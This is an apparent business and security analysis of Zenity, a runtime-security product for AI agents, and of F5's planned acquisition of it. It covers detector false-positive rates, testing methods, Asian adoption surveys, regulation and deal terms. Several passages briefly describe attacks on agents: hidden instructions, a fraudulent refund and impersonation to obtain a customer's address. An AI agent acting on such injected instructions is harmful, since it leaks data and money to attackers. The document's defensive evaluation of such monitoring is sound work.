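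Wrongful blocks interrupt long tasks much more often than short ones. The refund agent makes five tool calls per case, so a false positive rate of 0.1% per call would interrupt about one honest case in 200. At the same rate, a coding agent that takes 200 actions per task would be interrupted at least once in about 18% of tasks, if the errors are independent. A rate of 0.01% would reduce that to about 2%.

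Zenity's *Beyond Authorization* describes a sensible response to this problem, using different models for alerting and blocking. The alerting model is designed to catch as many attacks as possible, and a language model then filters its alerts. The blocking model is designed to produce few false positives, so it will miss more attacks. Darktrace, another security company, also warns that wrong automatic actions can disrupt critical operations, and argues against relying on a language model alone.

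Some companies accept more false positives when the possible harm is severe. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 says its cybersecurity filters will continue to block some harmless uses because the model has become more capable.

A more resistant model makes the detector's alerts less reliable. If the model reduced the malicious actions from 100 to 20, the same detector would catch 18 of the 20 and, at the higher false-positive rate, still flag about 1,000 legitimate actions. The company would be safer, but fewer than 2% of the alerts would be real, so its analysts would have even less reason to take one seriously.

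A single accuracy figure can hide all of this. Lasso Security's *Intent Security for Agentic Anomalies* advertises 99.83% threat detection and a response time under 50 milliseconds. If 99.83% is the share of attacks the product catches, it doesn't show how many legitimate actions the product flags. If it is the share of all actions the product judges correctly, a detector that never raised an alert would score higher in the example above, at 99.99%.

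### What an independent test would measure

No independent test of Zenity's detection appears to be public. On its product page, Zenity promises "fewer false alarms" and protection that doesn't interrupt legitimate work, but gives no detection rate or false positive rate.

A useful test would run the same agents on the same tasks with and without Zenity, and measure:

- how many attacks Zenity stops before they take effect, and how many it only reports afterwards
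- how many legitimate actions it flags or blocks
- how many tasks the agents still complete, and how much longer they take
- how the results change when attackers know the product and can adapt to it

The testers would need to report each platform separately, because Zenity has less information and control on some than on others. They would also need far more legitimate actions than the usual benchmarks contain. At about five tool calls per task, AgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks produce fewer than 500 actions. A detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% would probably flag one of them or none, and so would a detector with a rate of 0.01%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.01%, testers would need about 30,000 representative legitimate actions without a false alarm.

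They should also compare Zenity with a simple fixed rule, such as a list of permitted email recipients. If the rule stopped nearly as many attacks, the customer would be paying for intent analysis that added little. The comparison should include attacks that use permitted recipients, such as the fraudulent refund, because the list can't catch those.

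## Demand in Asia and the role of SoftBank, Hitachi and LG

Kliger told Gordon that Zenity had "a growing list of clients in Japan, Korea, and Singapore", but didn't say how many. He also said that agents were spreading in Asia as explosively as in the United States. Buyers in Asia have no better test results to rely on than buyers elsewhere.

Kliger also said that things were moving faster in Japan, Korea, Singapore and Australia than "in previous waves". He had just been talking about waves of AI security, which protected first models, then prompts and now agents, so he may have meant that companies are buying protection for agents sooner than they bought the earlier kinds. His words could also mean that agents themselves are spreading faster than earlier kinds of AI. Surveys of AI use can test only the claim about the spread of agents. Zenity would have to publish its sales by country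 to support the claim about protection.

### How many companies use agents

The best comparison, PwC Japan's *生成AIに関する実態調査2026 春 6カ国比較* (2026), includes Japan and Korea. It surveyed managers in six countries with the same questions in spring 2026. All of them worked for organisations with annual sales of at least ¥50 billion (roughly $300 million) and had some part in adopting generative AI. In Japan, 33% of 932 managers said their company had introduced agents or was introducing them, compared with 36% of 309 in Korea and 59% of 670 in the United States.

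The three-point gap between Japan and Korea could easily be due to chance, but the gap with the United States is too large. Agents may be spreading quickly in both Asian countries, but from a lower level than in America. "Introducing" includes companies that are still setting up their first agent, so the share with agents in regular use is probably lower than 33% or 36%. Another 38% in Japan and 45% in Korea were only considering agents.

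A broader Japanese survey suggests that regular use is still rare. For *DX 動向 2026* (2026), IPA, a government agency for information technology, surveyed 1,799 companies, many of them much smaller than those in PwC's sample. The use of agents was low in every department. For AI in general, 42.3% of companies had introduced it and another 15.7% were trying it out. Among companies that were using, testing or considering generative AI, 63.3% said individuals used it for their work, but only 11.9% had built it into a department's processes. Individual use such as asking a chatbot to shorten a report doesn't require Zenity's software to control tool calls.

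The highest adoption figure for Singapore comes from ServiceNow, which sells agents. *Singapore agentic AI adoption rises to 51% in 2026* (Mitchell, 2026) reports the company's survey of 200 senior leaders there. The share that had adopted "agentic AI" rose from 22% to 51% in a year, but only 10% had reworked their processes so that AI could complete a multi-step task from start to finish. The 10% is a closer measure of what Zenity's customers need to control.

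In a survey by the consultancy Deloitte, 32% of respondents in Singapore had moved at least 40% of their AI pilots into production, according to Tech Edition's *Deloitte report highlights rapid growth of agentic and physical AI in Singapore*. Deloitte had only 75 respondents there, so the 32% is about 24 people, and the pilots included AI other than agents.

The figures for Australia measure trust in agents rather than use of them. PagerDuty, which sells software for handling IT failures, reports in *The Evolving Agentic AI Landscape in APJ* (2025) that 88% of Australian executives would trust agents to act for them in a crisis, compared with 64% in Japan. OutSystems, which sells tools for building software, described both countries in a later survey as still moving from experiments to measurable results, according to FutureCIO's *APAC transitions from AI pilots to production study finds*.

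| Country | Who answered | Who paid | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 932 managers at large organisations, 2026 | A consultancy | Agents introduced or being introduced | 33% |
| Korea | 309 managers at large organisations, 2026 | A consultancy | Agents introduced or being introduced | 36% |
| Singapore | 200 senior leaders, 2026 | A seller of agents | "Agentic AI" adopted | 51% |
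| Australia | Executives, 2025 | A seller of IT software | Would trust agents in a crisis | 88% |

Only the first two rows of the table are comparable. ServiceNow and PwC asked different people different questions, so the table doesn't show that Singapore is ahead of Korea.

KPMG's *Asia Pacific companies are balancing AI ambition with ROI realities* (2026) draws on a single survey that includes all four countries. But its 521 executives come from six markets, an average of fewer than 90 each. With a sample of that size, a result of 50% for one market has a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

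Reported rates of agent use can depend more on the wording of the survey question than on the country. OutSystems found that 96% of organisations worldwide used agents "in some capacity", according to Frontier Enterprise's *Enterprises mainstream agentic AI, but concerned about sprawl*. McKinsey asked whether companies were scaling up agents in particular departments, and the highest share was 12%, in IT, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. A company with one experimental agent would count towards the 96% but not the 12%.

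### Whether agents are spreading faster than earlier AI

Measuring speed requires answers to the same question at different times. ServiceNow has such data for Singapore, where its figure rose 29 percentage points in a year.

Official statistics provide a rough comparison. The share of larger companies in Singapore that used AI rose from 16.7% in 2018 to 44% in 2023, or between five and six points a year, according to Marketing-Interactive. It reached 62.5% in 2024, according to PwC's *Helping SMEs sustain, not just adopt, AI will be key for Singapore*, which cites the digital economy report of the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency. So AI adoption had already sped up to more than 18 points a year before most companies considered agents. ServiceNow's 29 points would still be faster, but that figure comes from a seller's survey of 200 leaders and doesn't reliably extend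 the official statistics.

Smaller companies were far behind, with 14.5% using AI in 2024. Zenity sells mainly to large companies, so their low use of AI matters less for its business than for claims about Singapore as a whole.

In Japan, the use of generative AI is still growing fast. IPA found that the share of companies that had introduced it rose from 22.6% to 44.0% in a year, while their use of agents remained low. Among larger Japanese companies, PwC found that 43% were using generative AI in 2024, 56% in 2025 and 71% in 2026. Agents would have to spread very quickly to outpace that growth, and PwC gives only one figure for agents, which isn't enough to show whether they are.

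Even the Japanese government's own surveys of this kind differ widely. *企業等におけるAI利用の進展* (2026), a chapter of the annual white paper from the communications ministry (総務省), reports that 86.4% of respondents said their company used generative AI for at least one kind of work, almost twice IPA's figure. The ministry counted employees' use of AI for their own tasks and left out respondents who didn't know their company's policy on generative AI. IPA asked whether the company itself had introduced generative AI.

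Korean figures for the earlier wave of AI adoption are low and dated. *사업체의 AI 도입 현황 및 영향에 대한 탐색적 분석* (김, 2026) uses the Korea Labor Institute's survey of workplaces to show that 5.0% had adopted AI by the end of 2023, up from 1.5% in 2022. Even among workplaces with 500 or more employees, the figure was only 16.9%. PwC's 36% for agents is weak evidence of a dramatic rise, because PwC chose managers who were already involved with generative AI and neither survey tracks agents over time.

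Evidence from Singapore therefore gives some support to Kliger's claim about speed. Evidence from Japan points more to the rapid growth of ordinary generative AI, and the Korean and Australian figures are inconclusive.

### From using agents to paying for protection

A company with agents doesn't necessarily buy software to control them. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省) asked about this more directly than the other surveys. Only 10.4% of Japanese respondents said their company had an AI governance tool that detected risks or blocked attacks, compared with 19.9% in the United States and 31.4% in China. Among large Japanese companies, the share was 11.7%. These tools could include simple chatbot filters, so the share that monitors agents is probably smaller.

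Zenity can present Asia as an untapped market, with some evidence. PwC Japan found that 52% of managers in Japan, and the same share in Korea, wanted governance in place before AI came into full use, or at least kept ahead of AI wherever their company used it. Many companies that want controls have probably not bought any.

Companies may want something cheaper than a governance tool, such as a written policy. In the ministry's survey, 41.1% of Japanese respondents had company-wide guidelines, about four times as many as had a governance tool. IPA found that 49.5% of companies spent less than 0.3% of their sales on AI of all kinds. But the research firm Omdia found that 42% of the Asia-Pacific organisations it surveyed were allocating at least $1 million to agents over the next twelve months, according to Tech Edition's *APAC enterprises are funding AI agents*. Most of that planned spending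 will presumably go on the agents themselves.

How companies use AI also matters. Kliger told Gordon that Zenity focuses on regulated industries such as banking, telecoms and health care, where agents increasingly deal with customers. In PwC's survey, 27% of Japanese and 35% of Korean managers said their company offered generative AI services to outsiders, compared with 56% in the United States. When a company uses AI only internally, fewer outsiders can send its agents hidden instructions.

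### What the three groups do with agents

The three Asian investors are investment vehicles, not the operating companies that most people associate with their names. SoftBank Vision Fund 2 is a fund of SoftBank Group, while SoftBank Corp., Zenity's telecoms customer, has its own management and outside shareholders. Hitachi Ventures and LG Technology Ventures invest on behalf of industrial groups, but this doesn't commit any Hitachi or LG business to using Zenity's product.

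| Group | Investor in Zenity | Work with AI agents or assistants | Known to use Zenity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | SoftBank Vision Fund 2 | Employees' custom GPTs and a telephone agent for customer service | Yes, SoftBank Corp. |
| Hitachi | Hitachi Ventures | Fault diagnosis in factories | No |
| LG | LG Technology Ventures | Its own language models and an assistant for employees | No |

#### SoftBank

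When SoftBank and OpenAI launched a joint venture in Japan in November 2025, they said SoftBank Corp. had created about 2.5 million AI assistants, known as custom GPTs, for internal use. Many of these may be just saved instructions, for example to summarise a contract in a certain format. A custom GPT becomes an agent only if it can use other software, and SoftBank didn't say how many can. But nobody could check 2.5 million by hand, so SoftBank has a use for software that lists them and picks out those with access to company data.

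The SoftBank group also sells agents. Its subsidiary Gen-AX makes X-Ghost, which answers customers' telephone calls at any hour and can look up or enter information in a company's systems. According to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, one AI talks to the customer while a second monitors the conversation and the system's behaviour in real time and can intervene. The group therefore already has its own form of runtime enforcement, at least for this product.

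#### Hitachi

Hitachi makes industrial equipment and builds and runs computer systems for other companies. In April 2025, Hitachi and the air conditioner manufacturer Daikin announced a trial of an agent that helps factory maintenance workers. A worker who notices something odd describes it on a tablet, and the agent indicates whether it is a fault, its probable cause and what to do. The companies gave the agent equipment drawings and past maintenance records, arranged so the software can follow the connections between parts.

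This agent mainly gives advice, and a person still carries out the repair. A wrong answer could mean hours of lost production, but a worker has a chance to notice it first. According to the ministry, users also want the agent to handle equipment control. If that came to mean operating the machines, a monitor would have to judge whether a command was safe for that machine at that moment. Zenity's announcement doesn't mention industrial control among the systems it covers.

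#### LG

LG develops its own language models, called EXAONE, through its research division, LG AI Research. In August 2024, LG began offering its employees ChatEXAONE, an assistant based on those models. It searches and summarises documents and helps with programming. LG CNS, the group's IT services company, sells a platform called AgenticWorks that other companies can use to build agents.

LG would be a harder customer for Zenity than SoftBank. Zenity says it can secure agents built with any framework, but the products it names are all American. Zenity has not announced a ready-made connection for an assistant built on LG's own models, so the two companies would probably have to develop one.

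### What a strategic investor can bring

A venture fund mainly wants its shares to gain value. A strategic investor, usually a large company or its fund, also hopes to learn about a technology or use it in its own business. Such an investor can help a Tel Aviv start-up in three ways besides providing money.

- **A first customer:** A company within the group can try the product on a large scale. Its requirements, for example for Japanese-language support, help the supplier prepare for other buyers in the country.
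- **Resale:** An IT services company that already manages a bank's systems can add the product to its contract. The bank then doesn't have to assess and sign up an unfamiliar foreign supplier by itself.
- **Local credibility:** A security manager in Osaka may never have heard of Zenity but will know SoftBank. A well-known backer also suggests that the supplier will still be there in a few years.

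LG Technology Ventures helps the companies it invests in form partnerships with LG companies, according to *Foley Represents LG Technology Ventures as Investor in $125M Series C*, a notice from the fund's lawyers, Foley & Lardner. Zenity's announcement doesn't mention a partnership or resale agreement with LG, Hitachi or SoftBank.

Strategic investors can also deter customers. Rival Japanese telecoms companies may not want a security supplier partly owned by SoftBank's group, particularly one that can read their employees' conversations with agents. A minority shareholder has no automatic right to customers' data, but Zenity might still have to reassure these companies.

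#### How much SoftBank's endorsement is worth

Zenity's announcement quotes Tadashi Iida, who is responsible for security and risk at SoftBank Corp.: "Zenity enables us to confidently deploy AI agents across the enterprise". He credited the product with "visibility and governance", which correspond to its inventory and access checks. He didn't mention blocked attacks, false alarms, or how many of SoftBank's agents Zenity covers.

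A customer's endorsement of Zenity is weaker evidence when the customer's group holds Zenity shares. SoftBank Group profits if the praise helps Zenity sell more, because sales raise the value of the group's stake. The customer may also have chosen the product partly because a fund in the same group had invested, rather than because it did best in a comparison. SoftBank Group is also a large shareholder in OpenAI, which benefits when companies buy more agents, and companies will buy more if they believe they can control them.

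This suspicion has limits. Iida would be blamed for a serious leak at SoftBank Corp., and the fund's gain on a small stake would do little to make up for that. If SoftBank Corp. used Zenity first and the fund invested because of that experience, the investment would support the endorsement. If the fund invested first, the group may have encouraged the purchase. Zenity hasn't said which happened first.

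The statement is good evidence that a large Asian company uses Zenity, but poor evidence of how well the product works. Stronger evidence would come from a customer in Japan or Korea that has no shareholder in common with Zenity and publishes how many alerts it received and how many were real. If F5's purchase goes through, it will end the funds' shareholdings and remove this conflict of interest from later endorsements.

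Hitachi and LG have given no comparable endorsement. The announcement lists their funds only as investors, and so do notices from the funds' lawyers (Foley & Lardner for LG and EBN for Hitachi).

### What Asian rules require

Rules can create demand even where companies see little danger, because a bank that must show a regulator how it supervises AI will pay for records. The rules in the four countries differ in how binding they are, and most were not written with agents in mind.

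| Rule | Binding? | Logging | Human approval | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea's AI Basic Act | Yes | Records of safety measures for high-impact AI | Human oversight of high-impact AI, but not approval of each action | Required for the largest models |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | No | Recommended | Recommended for important or irreversible actions | Recommended |
| Japan's AI Promotion Act | Yes, but without penalties | Not required | Not required | Not required |
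| Japan's AI Guidelines for Business | No | Recommended where reasonable | Recommended where appropriate | Recommended |

#### Korea

According to PwC Japan, Korea was the first country in Asia to pass a comprehensive AI law. The AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its strictest general duties apply to "high-impact" AI, in areas such as health care, energy, recruitment and lending. Companies that provide such systems must manage the risks, arrange human oversight and keep records of their safety measures.

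An agent that screens loan applications could fall under these duties, but one that books meeting rooms would not, even if it had far too much access to employees' email. The law also applies mainly to companies that develop AI or offer products and services based on it, so a company that only uses an agent internally may have few obligations. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so a large bank would worry more about its reputation and its financial regulator.

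#### Singapore

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. It comes closer to describing what Zenity sells than the other rules in the table do. The framework advises companies to limit which tools and data an agent can use, decide in advance which actions need a person's approval, and log and monitor what the agent does after launch.

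The framework is voluntary. A shop could follow it for the refund agent by capping refunds, sending larger ones to an employee and keeping the payment system's own records. A company with thousands of agents on several platforms would find this much harder without specialised software.

#### Japan and Australia

TechNode Global calls Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 "innovation-first." Under the law, businesses should use AI actively and cooperate with government policy, but they face no fines if they don't. The government's voluntary AI Guidelines for Business give more practical advice. They recommend keeping logs so that someone can later check how an AI system reached a result, and involving people in decisions where appropriate.

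Australia has also relied on voluntary guidance, including its Voluntary AI Safety Standard, which recommends monitoring AI after launch, keeping records and making sure that people can intervene. The standard applies to AI in general, so a company has to work out what intervention means for an agent that makes five tool calls in a few seconds.

#### Financial regulators

Banks and insurers face more pressure than other companies because regulators already inspect how they manage technology. In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the central bank and financial regulator, proposed guidelines on AI risk that explicitly cover agents. Under the proposal, a financial institution would keep an inventory of its AI, assess how much harm each use could do, and apply human oversight and monitoring accordingly. The authority's guidelines aren't legally binding, but the authority considers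 how well an institution follows them when judging that institution's risk.

In Australia, a binding standard on operational risk has applied to banks, insurers and pension funds since July 2025. It requires them to keep critical services running and to manage the risks from important suppliers, which can include the supplier of an agent. It doesn't prescribe how to log or approve an agent's actions. Japan's Financial Services Agency has been more cautious about new rules. In a discussion paper in March 2025, it encouraged financial companies to use AI and warned that holding back also carried risks.

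None of these rules requires a company to buy software that blocks tool calls. They give companies more reason to buy Zenity's inventory and records, which a bank could show to an inspector, than its analysis of intent. But a bank could also get much of that inventory and record-keeping from the platforms on which it builds its agents.

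## Competitors, bundled products and the sale to F5

Zenity competes with other start-ups, with the owners of the platforms agents run on, and with large security companies. In December 2026 it agreed to be acquired by F5.

### Other specialists

Two other specialists raised about as much as Zenity in 2026. Ynetnews reported $120 million for Oasis Security, and Riley reported $150 million for Sentra. The three companies control different things, as the retailer's support agent shows:

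| Company | Raised in 2026 | What it controls | What it would do about the support agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zenity | $125 million | Agents' settings and their individual actions | Flag the unneeded write access and check tool calls |
| Oasis | $120 million | The access an agent gets for each task | Let the agent read an order, then withdraw the access |
| Sentra | $150 million | Which people, accounts and agents can reach each dataset | Show that the agent can reach every customer's orders |

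A large company might buy more than one of these products, but none of them deals easily with the stalker who poses as a customer's assistant. Oasis would probably grant access to the delivery address because the task requires it, and Sentra's map would show an agent accessing data it is supposed to access. Zenity examines the request, but it has published no figures on how often it would recognise the lie.

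Token Security, Aembit and Lasso Security each sell one part of what Zenity offers.

Norwest's Assaf Harel said in Zenity's funding announcement that Zenity had the largest "footprint" among Fortune 1000 customers. That may be true, but the market is still small. KBY Technologies' *F5 Zenity Deal* cites a count by the trade publication GovInfoSecurity of more than 50 enterprise customers, mostly from the Global 2000. Even if 50 of them were in the Fortune 1000, they would make up only 5% of that list.

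### A specialist or the platform's own controls

Microsoft, Google and Amazon have their own security products. Microsoft's Defender checks the actions of Copilot Studio agents, and each new Copilot Studio agent now gets its own identity, according to KBY Technologies. Amazon's gateway enforces rules that customers write for tool calls. Google agreed to buy Wiz, a cloud security company, for $32 billion, according to Ynetnews' *Palo Alto Networks acquires Israel's CyberArk in $25 billion deal*.

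#### The case for the platform

A platform's owner controls what outside products can see and do. In Copilot Studio, Zenity and Defender currently work under the same one-second limit, but Microsoft could give its own product better access at any time.

The built-in controls are also more convenient because the customer already has a contract with Microsoft or Amazon and doesn't need to send its employees' conversations to another supplier.

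Buying from a specialist also adds an expense. Zenity doesn't publish prices, but F5's forecast suggests annual revenue of $27 million to $40 million in 2027, which would be about $540,000 to $800,000 per customer if there were 50 customers. The real average is probably lower, because Zenity already has more than 50 and expects to add others. It is still a large sum for a customer whose existing platform includes some of the same functions.

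#### The case for a specialist

Built-in controls are less attractive to a company that uses several platforms. Suppose it has agents in Copilot Studio, on Amazon Bedrock and in Cursor, and wants to stop them from sending customer records to outsiders. Without a specialist vendor, it has to set up a policy in Defender, a Cedar rule at Amazon's gateway and a hook in Cursor. It also has to keep all three up to date and search three sets of logs after a leak.

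Zenity offers a single control panel for these environments. Combining their inventories is easier than enforcing rules across them, because what Zenity can block or change still depends on the platform.

Specialists also offer some independence. Microsoft has less reason than an outsider to look for embarrassing flaws in Copilot Studio, and Zenity Labs found one that Microsoft rated critical. But Microsoft's fix protected all its customers, so a company can benefit from independent research without buying the researchers' product.

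Zenity is not fully independent of Microsoft either. Microsoft's venture arm, M12, has invested in it, and Zenity needs Microsoft's permission to check Copilot Studio agents. According to Futurum, an analyst firm cited by KBY Technologies, Zenity also contributes to Microsoft's risk scores for agents, and the sale will make it part of one of Microsoft's competitors in security. Microsoft could restrict Zenity's access, although doing so would annoy customers who use both Microsoft's and Zenity's products. KBY Technologies found no comment from Microsoft.

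A company with nearly all its agents on one platform should therefore start with the built-in controls. It should pay for a specialist product only if a trial on its own agents shows that it stops more harm. A company with agents on several platforms has a stronger reason to buy one, since a combined inventory is useful even if the analysis of intent adds little.

### The large companies' purchases

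Large technology companies have agreed to buy many security suppliers since the start of 2025:

| Buyer | Company | Price | What the company protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Zscaler | $43.9 billion | Traffic between employees, applications and the internet |
| Google | Wiz | $32 billion | Cloud systems |
| Palo Alto Networks | CyberArk | $25 billion | Logins and powerful accounts |
| ServiceNow | Armis | $7.75 billion | Connected devices |
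| F5 | Zenity | About $700 million | AI agents |
| F5 | CalypsoAI | $180 million | AI models and applications |

Most of this money went to companies whose main business isn't AI agents. The list therefore shows that large suppliers want to sell a complete range of security products, but it is weaker evidence of demand for agent security.

CrowdStrike's agreement to buy Zscaler, which Deutscher dates to November 2026, matters most to Zenity. CrowdStrike already collects records from ChatGPT Enterprise and checks actions in Copilot Studio. Zscaler would give CrowdStrike a position on the network, much as F5 will for Zenity. Otto reported that CrowdStrike was also buying Fiddler and Dreadnode to add monitoring and testing of AI. If these deals go through, F5 and Zenity will face a much larger competitor that can combine the same two kinds of control.

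Palo Alto Networks, which Gartner calls the "company to beat" in AI security platforms, is also still buying companies. Deutscher reports that it agreed in November to pay $4.5 billion for the AI start-up Applied Compute.

#### How F5 assembled its AI products

F5 bought CalypsoAI in September 2025. CalypsoAI's software attacks a customer's AI systems to find weaknesses, and screens model inputs and outputs for prompt injection and leaks. SiliconANGLE's *F5 acquires AI security provider CalypsoAI for $180M* (2025) described the deal as all cash, while SecurityWeek reported that F5 would pay "mainly in cash".

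In June 2026 F5 bought SurePath AI, a Colorado company that uses network analysis to find AI tools without connecting to each application separately (Techzine, *F5 launches AI security platform and buys SurePath AI*). Alspach (2026) reports in *F5 CEO On Massive AI Security Opportunity* that F5 combined SurePath AI with CalypsoAI's testing and guardrails to form the F5 AI Security Platform.

F5 could therefore already find AI tools, test models and screen their traffic. It bought Zenity less than six months later because it still lacked an account of each agent's task and connections to the platforms where agents run. According to KBY Technologies, Futurum counts Zenity as F5's fourth AI-related purchase since June 2025. KBY comments that the four purchases do not yet form a single product.

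F5 designed its platform to work on customers' own premises, including on networks with no outside connection. Zenity, however, will remain available as a separate online service, according to GovInfoSecurity's report as cited by KBY Technologies. A bank that chose F5 because its data must stay on site may have to wait for a version of Zenity that it can run itself.

### The terms of F5's purchase

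F5 announced the deal on 3 December 2026. InsiderPost's *F5 to acquire Zenity for $700 million* (2026), an AI-written summary of F5's filing with the American securities regulator, and KBY Technologies' account of the press release give these terms:

- **What F5 is buying:** all of Zenity's issued shares.
- **Price:** about $700 million on a cash-free, debt-free basis, with the usual adjustments at closing.
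- **Staff:** additional F5 equity to keep Zenity's employees.
- **Financing:** F5's own cash and a new unsecured loan of up to $500 million.
- **Closing:** between January and March 2027, if regulators approve.

The agreement has no financing condition, so F5 can't withdraw just because it fails to get the loan. The Jerusalem Post's *Huge exit* names Bank of America as the lender.

#### The effect on F5's forecasts

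F5 raised its forecast for revenue growth in the 2027 financial year from 8–9% to 9–10%. Zenity's expected $20 million accounts for only part of the increase. F5's annualized sales were about $3.1 billion in mid-2025, based on the quarterly figure in SiliconANGLE's report on CalypsoAI, so one percentage point is worth at least $31 million. According to Deutscher, F5 attributed the rest to a clearer view of the year ahead.

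Despite the higher sales, the company lowered its forecast for adjusted earnings to $17.25–17.55 a share, from $18.00–18.30 in October, according to Faisal (2026), in *F5 to Buy AI Agent Security Startup Zenity for $700 Million*. The midpoint fell by 75 cents, or 4.1%.

F5 also expects the deal to reduce its operating margin, the share of sales left after running costs, by about one percentage point. The Jerusalem Post reports that this would put the margin at the lower end of a 33–35% range. As a rough calculation, F5 would make an operating profit of $1,061 million on sales of $3.12 billion at a 34% margin. Adding Zenity's $20 million in sales and lowering the margin to 33% would reduce that profit to $1,036 million. Profit would fall by about $25 million while sales rose by $20 million, so costs would rise by about $45 million. That increase includes F5's spending on combining the products,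 so it doesn't measure Zenity's own losses.

F5 forecasts that Zenity will add at least one percentage point to its growth in each of the following two years. At $31 million a point, Zenity's contribution would rise from $20 million in 2027 to at least $51 million in 2028 and $82 million in 2029. The $20 million covers only part of a year and is equivalent to $27 million to $40 million over a full year, so $51 million would be 1.3 to 1.9 times the full-year pace. Zenity told its August investors that its revenue was tripling every year, but F5's minimum forecast doesn't require revenue to keep tripling.

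### Why some reports say $900 million

Globes reported a price of $900 million, made up of $750 million in cash and $150 million in F5 stock. The Jerusalem Post also put the deal at roughly $900 million. A few days before the announcement, Calcalist had reported talks about a deal worth around $1 billion in cash and stock, according to *F5 in Talks to Buy AI Agent Security Startup Zenity* (Faisal, 2026).

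Part of the gap probably comes from how F5 states the price. A cash-free, debt-free price covers only the business, and the buyer adjusts it at closing for the company's cash and debt. If Zenity had $50 million in the bank and no debt, F5 would pay $750 million, the cash amount in Globes' report. If the $150 million in stock were the equity for retaining employees, the total would be $900 million.

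This explanation is an inference, and F5 has confirmed neither amount, but the part about cash is plausible. Zenity received about $115 million of new capital in August. If each of its 260 employees costs $250,000 a year, it would spend $27 million to $43 million on them before the sale closes, leaving roughly $80 million. That estimate excludes other costs, income from customers and money from earlier rounds. F5 would then pay about $780 million in cash, which is close to Globes' figure.

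The stock is harder to explain. The Jerusalem Post adds the retention equity to the $900 million, for a total of nearly $1 billion. Globes reports that both investors and employees will receive F5 shares, although F5 has no need to retain investors. If the stock is for retention, it is unusually large, at 21% of the $700 million. When ServiceNow bought Armis, retention grants were expected to raise the value from $7.75 billion to more than $8 billion, an increase of a little over 3%, according to Ynetnews' *ServiceNow to acquire Israeli cybersecurity firm Armis for $7.75 billion*. The difference is large, although a buyer may need to offer proportionately more at a small company whose main asset is its staff.

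Globes reports that each founder owns 10% and will receive about $100 million in cash, but 10% of $750 million is only $75 million.

The $700 million figure is the better measure of what F5 is paying for the business, because F5 reported it to a regulator. The $900 million figure may be a fair estimate of the total that shareholders and employees will receive, but nobody has published a breakdown that confirms it.

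### What the August investors gain

If the $500 million valuation that Globes reported for August was post-money, a sale at $700 million would turn the investors' $125 million into $175 million, or 1.4 times what they invested. A sale at $900 million would turn it into $225 million, or 1.8 times.

The return is lower if $500 million was the pre-money valuation. Only about $115 million of the round went to the company, so the post-money valuation would then have been $615 million.

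| Amount shared among shareholders | If $500 million included the new money | If it did not |
|---|---|---|
| $700 million | 1.4 times | 1.1 times |
| $780 million, with $80 million of unspent cash | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| $900 million | 1.8 times | 1.5 times |

The middle row is probably the fairest comparison. The August valuation included the company's cash, while F5's $700 million excludes it. The $900 million overstates the investors' return if part of it goes to employees as retention equity.

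The sale came four months after the round, but the round's investors will be paid only at closing, five to eight months after they invested. A gain of 10% to 60% in that time is good, though modest for venture capital, where a few large successes have to make up for the losses on many failures. Vertex stands to make far more, 20 to 30 times its original investment from 2021, according to Globes.

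#### What preferred terms could change

These calculations assume that every share receives the same amount. Venture investors usually buy preferred shares, which give them special rights in a sale, and Zenity hasn't published its terms.

The most common right lets investors choose between getting their original money back and taking their share of the sale price. With a quarter of the company, the August investors would choose $175 million over the $125 million they put in, so this right wouldn't change what they receive. It would have protected them if F5 had paid less than $500 million.

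A less common right, called participation, gives investors both. If only the August investors had it, they would first take back $125 million and then receive a quarter of the remaining $575 million, for a total of about $269 million, or 2.2 times their investment. The additional $94 million would come from the founders, the employees and the earlier investors.

### The price as a multiple of revenue

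F5 expects $20 million from Zenity between closing and the end of September 2027. Its annual pace, and therefore the price relative to revenue, depends on when the deal closes:

| Closing date | Months counted | Revenue at an annual pace | $700 million as a multiple | $900 million as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of January | 9 | $27 million | 26 | 34 |
| End of March | 6 | $40 million | 17.5 | 22.5 |

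Dividing $700 million by $20 million gives 35, which is too high because the $20 million covers only part of a year. The table assumes that revenue arrives evenly over the months and that F5's forecast is accurate. The forecast is likely to be cautious, because F5 has just disappointed its shareholders. If it is, the actual multiple is lower than the table shows.

The table also uses future revenue. Zenity's revenue in the year before the sale was presumably smaller, so the price would be a higher multiple of it. But Kliger said in August that annual revenue was already "tens of millions of dollars". If he meant at least $20 million, F5's forecast implies that revenue will at most double by mid-2027. Either growth is slowing, F5 is being cautious, or Kliger was counting signed contracts that Zenity had not yet recorded as revenue.

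The price makes sense only if Zenity grows substantially inside F5. If Zenity's revenue reached $82 million in 2029, as F5's minimum forecast implies, F5 would have paid about 8.5 times that year's revenue. Some of the growth may also come from customers who buy more of F5's other products because F5 sells Zenity.

F5 paid 3.8 times the $185 million Zenity had raised and more than four times what CalypsoAI had raised. By this crude measure, F5 didn't pay a premium for agent security.

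### Confirmed demand or difficulty staying independent

The sale can be read as proof that companies want to control their agents. F5 is paying 40% more than the reported August valuation, and it is borrowing up to $500 million and accepting lower earnings to enter the market. In July its chief executive, François Locoh-Donou, told Alspach that AI models were vulnerable but that companies were deploying them at scale anyway because they "cannot wait" for the benefits.

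But the price reflects the sales F5 expects, not sales already made. F5 also needed a new source of growth. *F5 stock suffers worst day in more than a decade* (Bishop, 2026) reports that its shares fell about 20% on 28 October, after it forecast slower growth and lower margins for the 2027 financial year. At the same time, F5 planned to double its team of specialist AI security salespeople and more than double its marketing in that area. Five weeks later it bought another product for them to sell. Zenity's renewal rate, or the number of customers who chose it over controls they already had, would be better evidence of demand.

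The other reading is that specialists struggle to stay independent. Zenity raised money to expand in Europe and Asia, then agreed to sell before it could have spent most of it. Under F5's terms, the value of any unspent cash goes to Zenity's shareholders, so much of the August money may return to investors instead of funding expansion. Zenity also depended on other companies' platforms to stop agents, and Microsoft and CrowdStrike could offer similar controls to their existing customers.

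This doesn't show that Zenity was in trouble. A company with tens of millions of dollars in the bank doesn't have to sell within four months, and Oasis and Sentra both raised money in 2026. Early shareholders such as Vertex also had an ordinary reason to accept, since they could take a large profit and avoid the risk of competing with much bigger companies.

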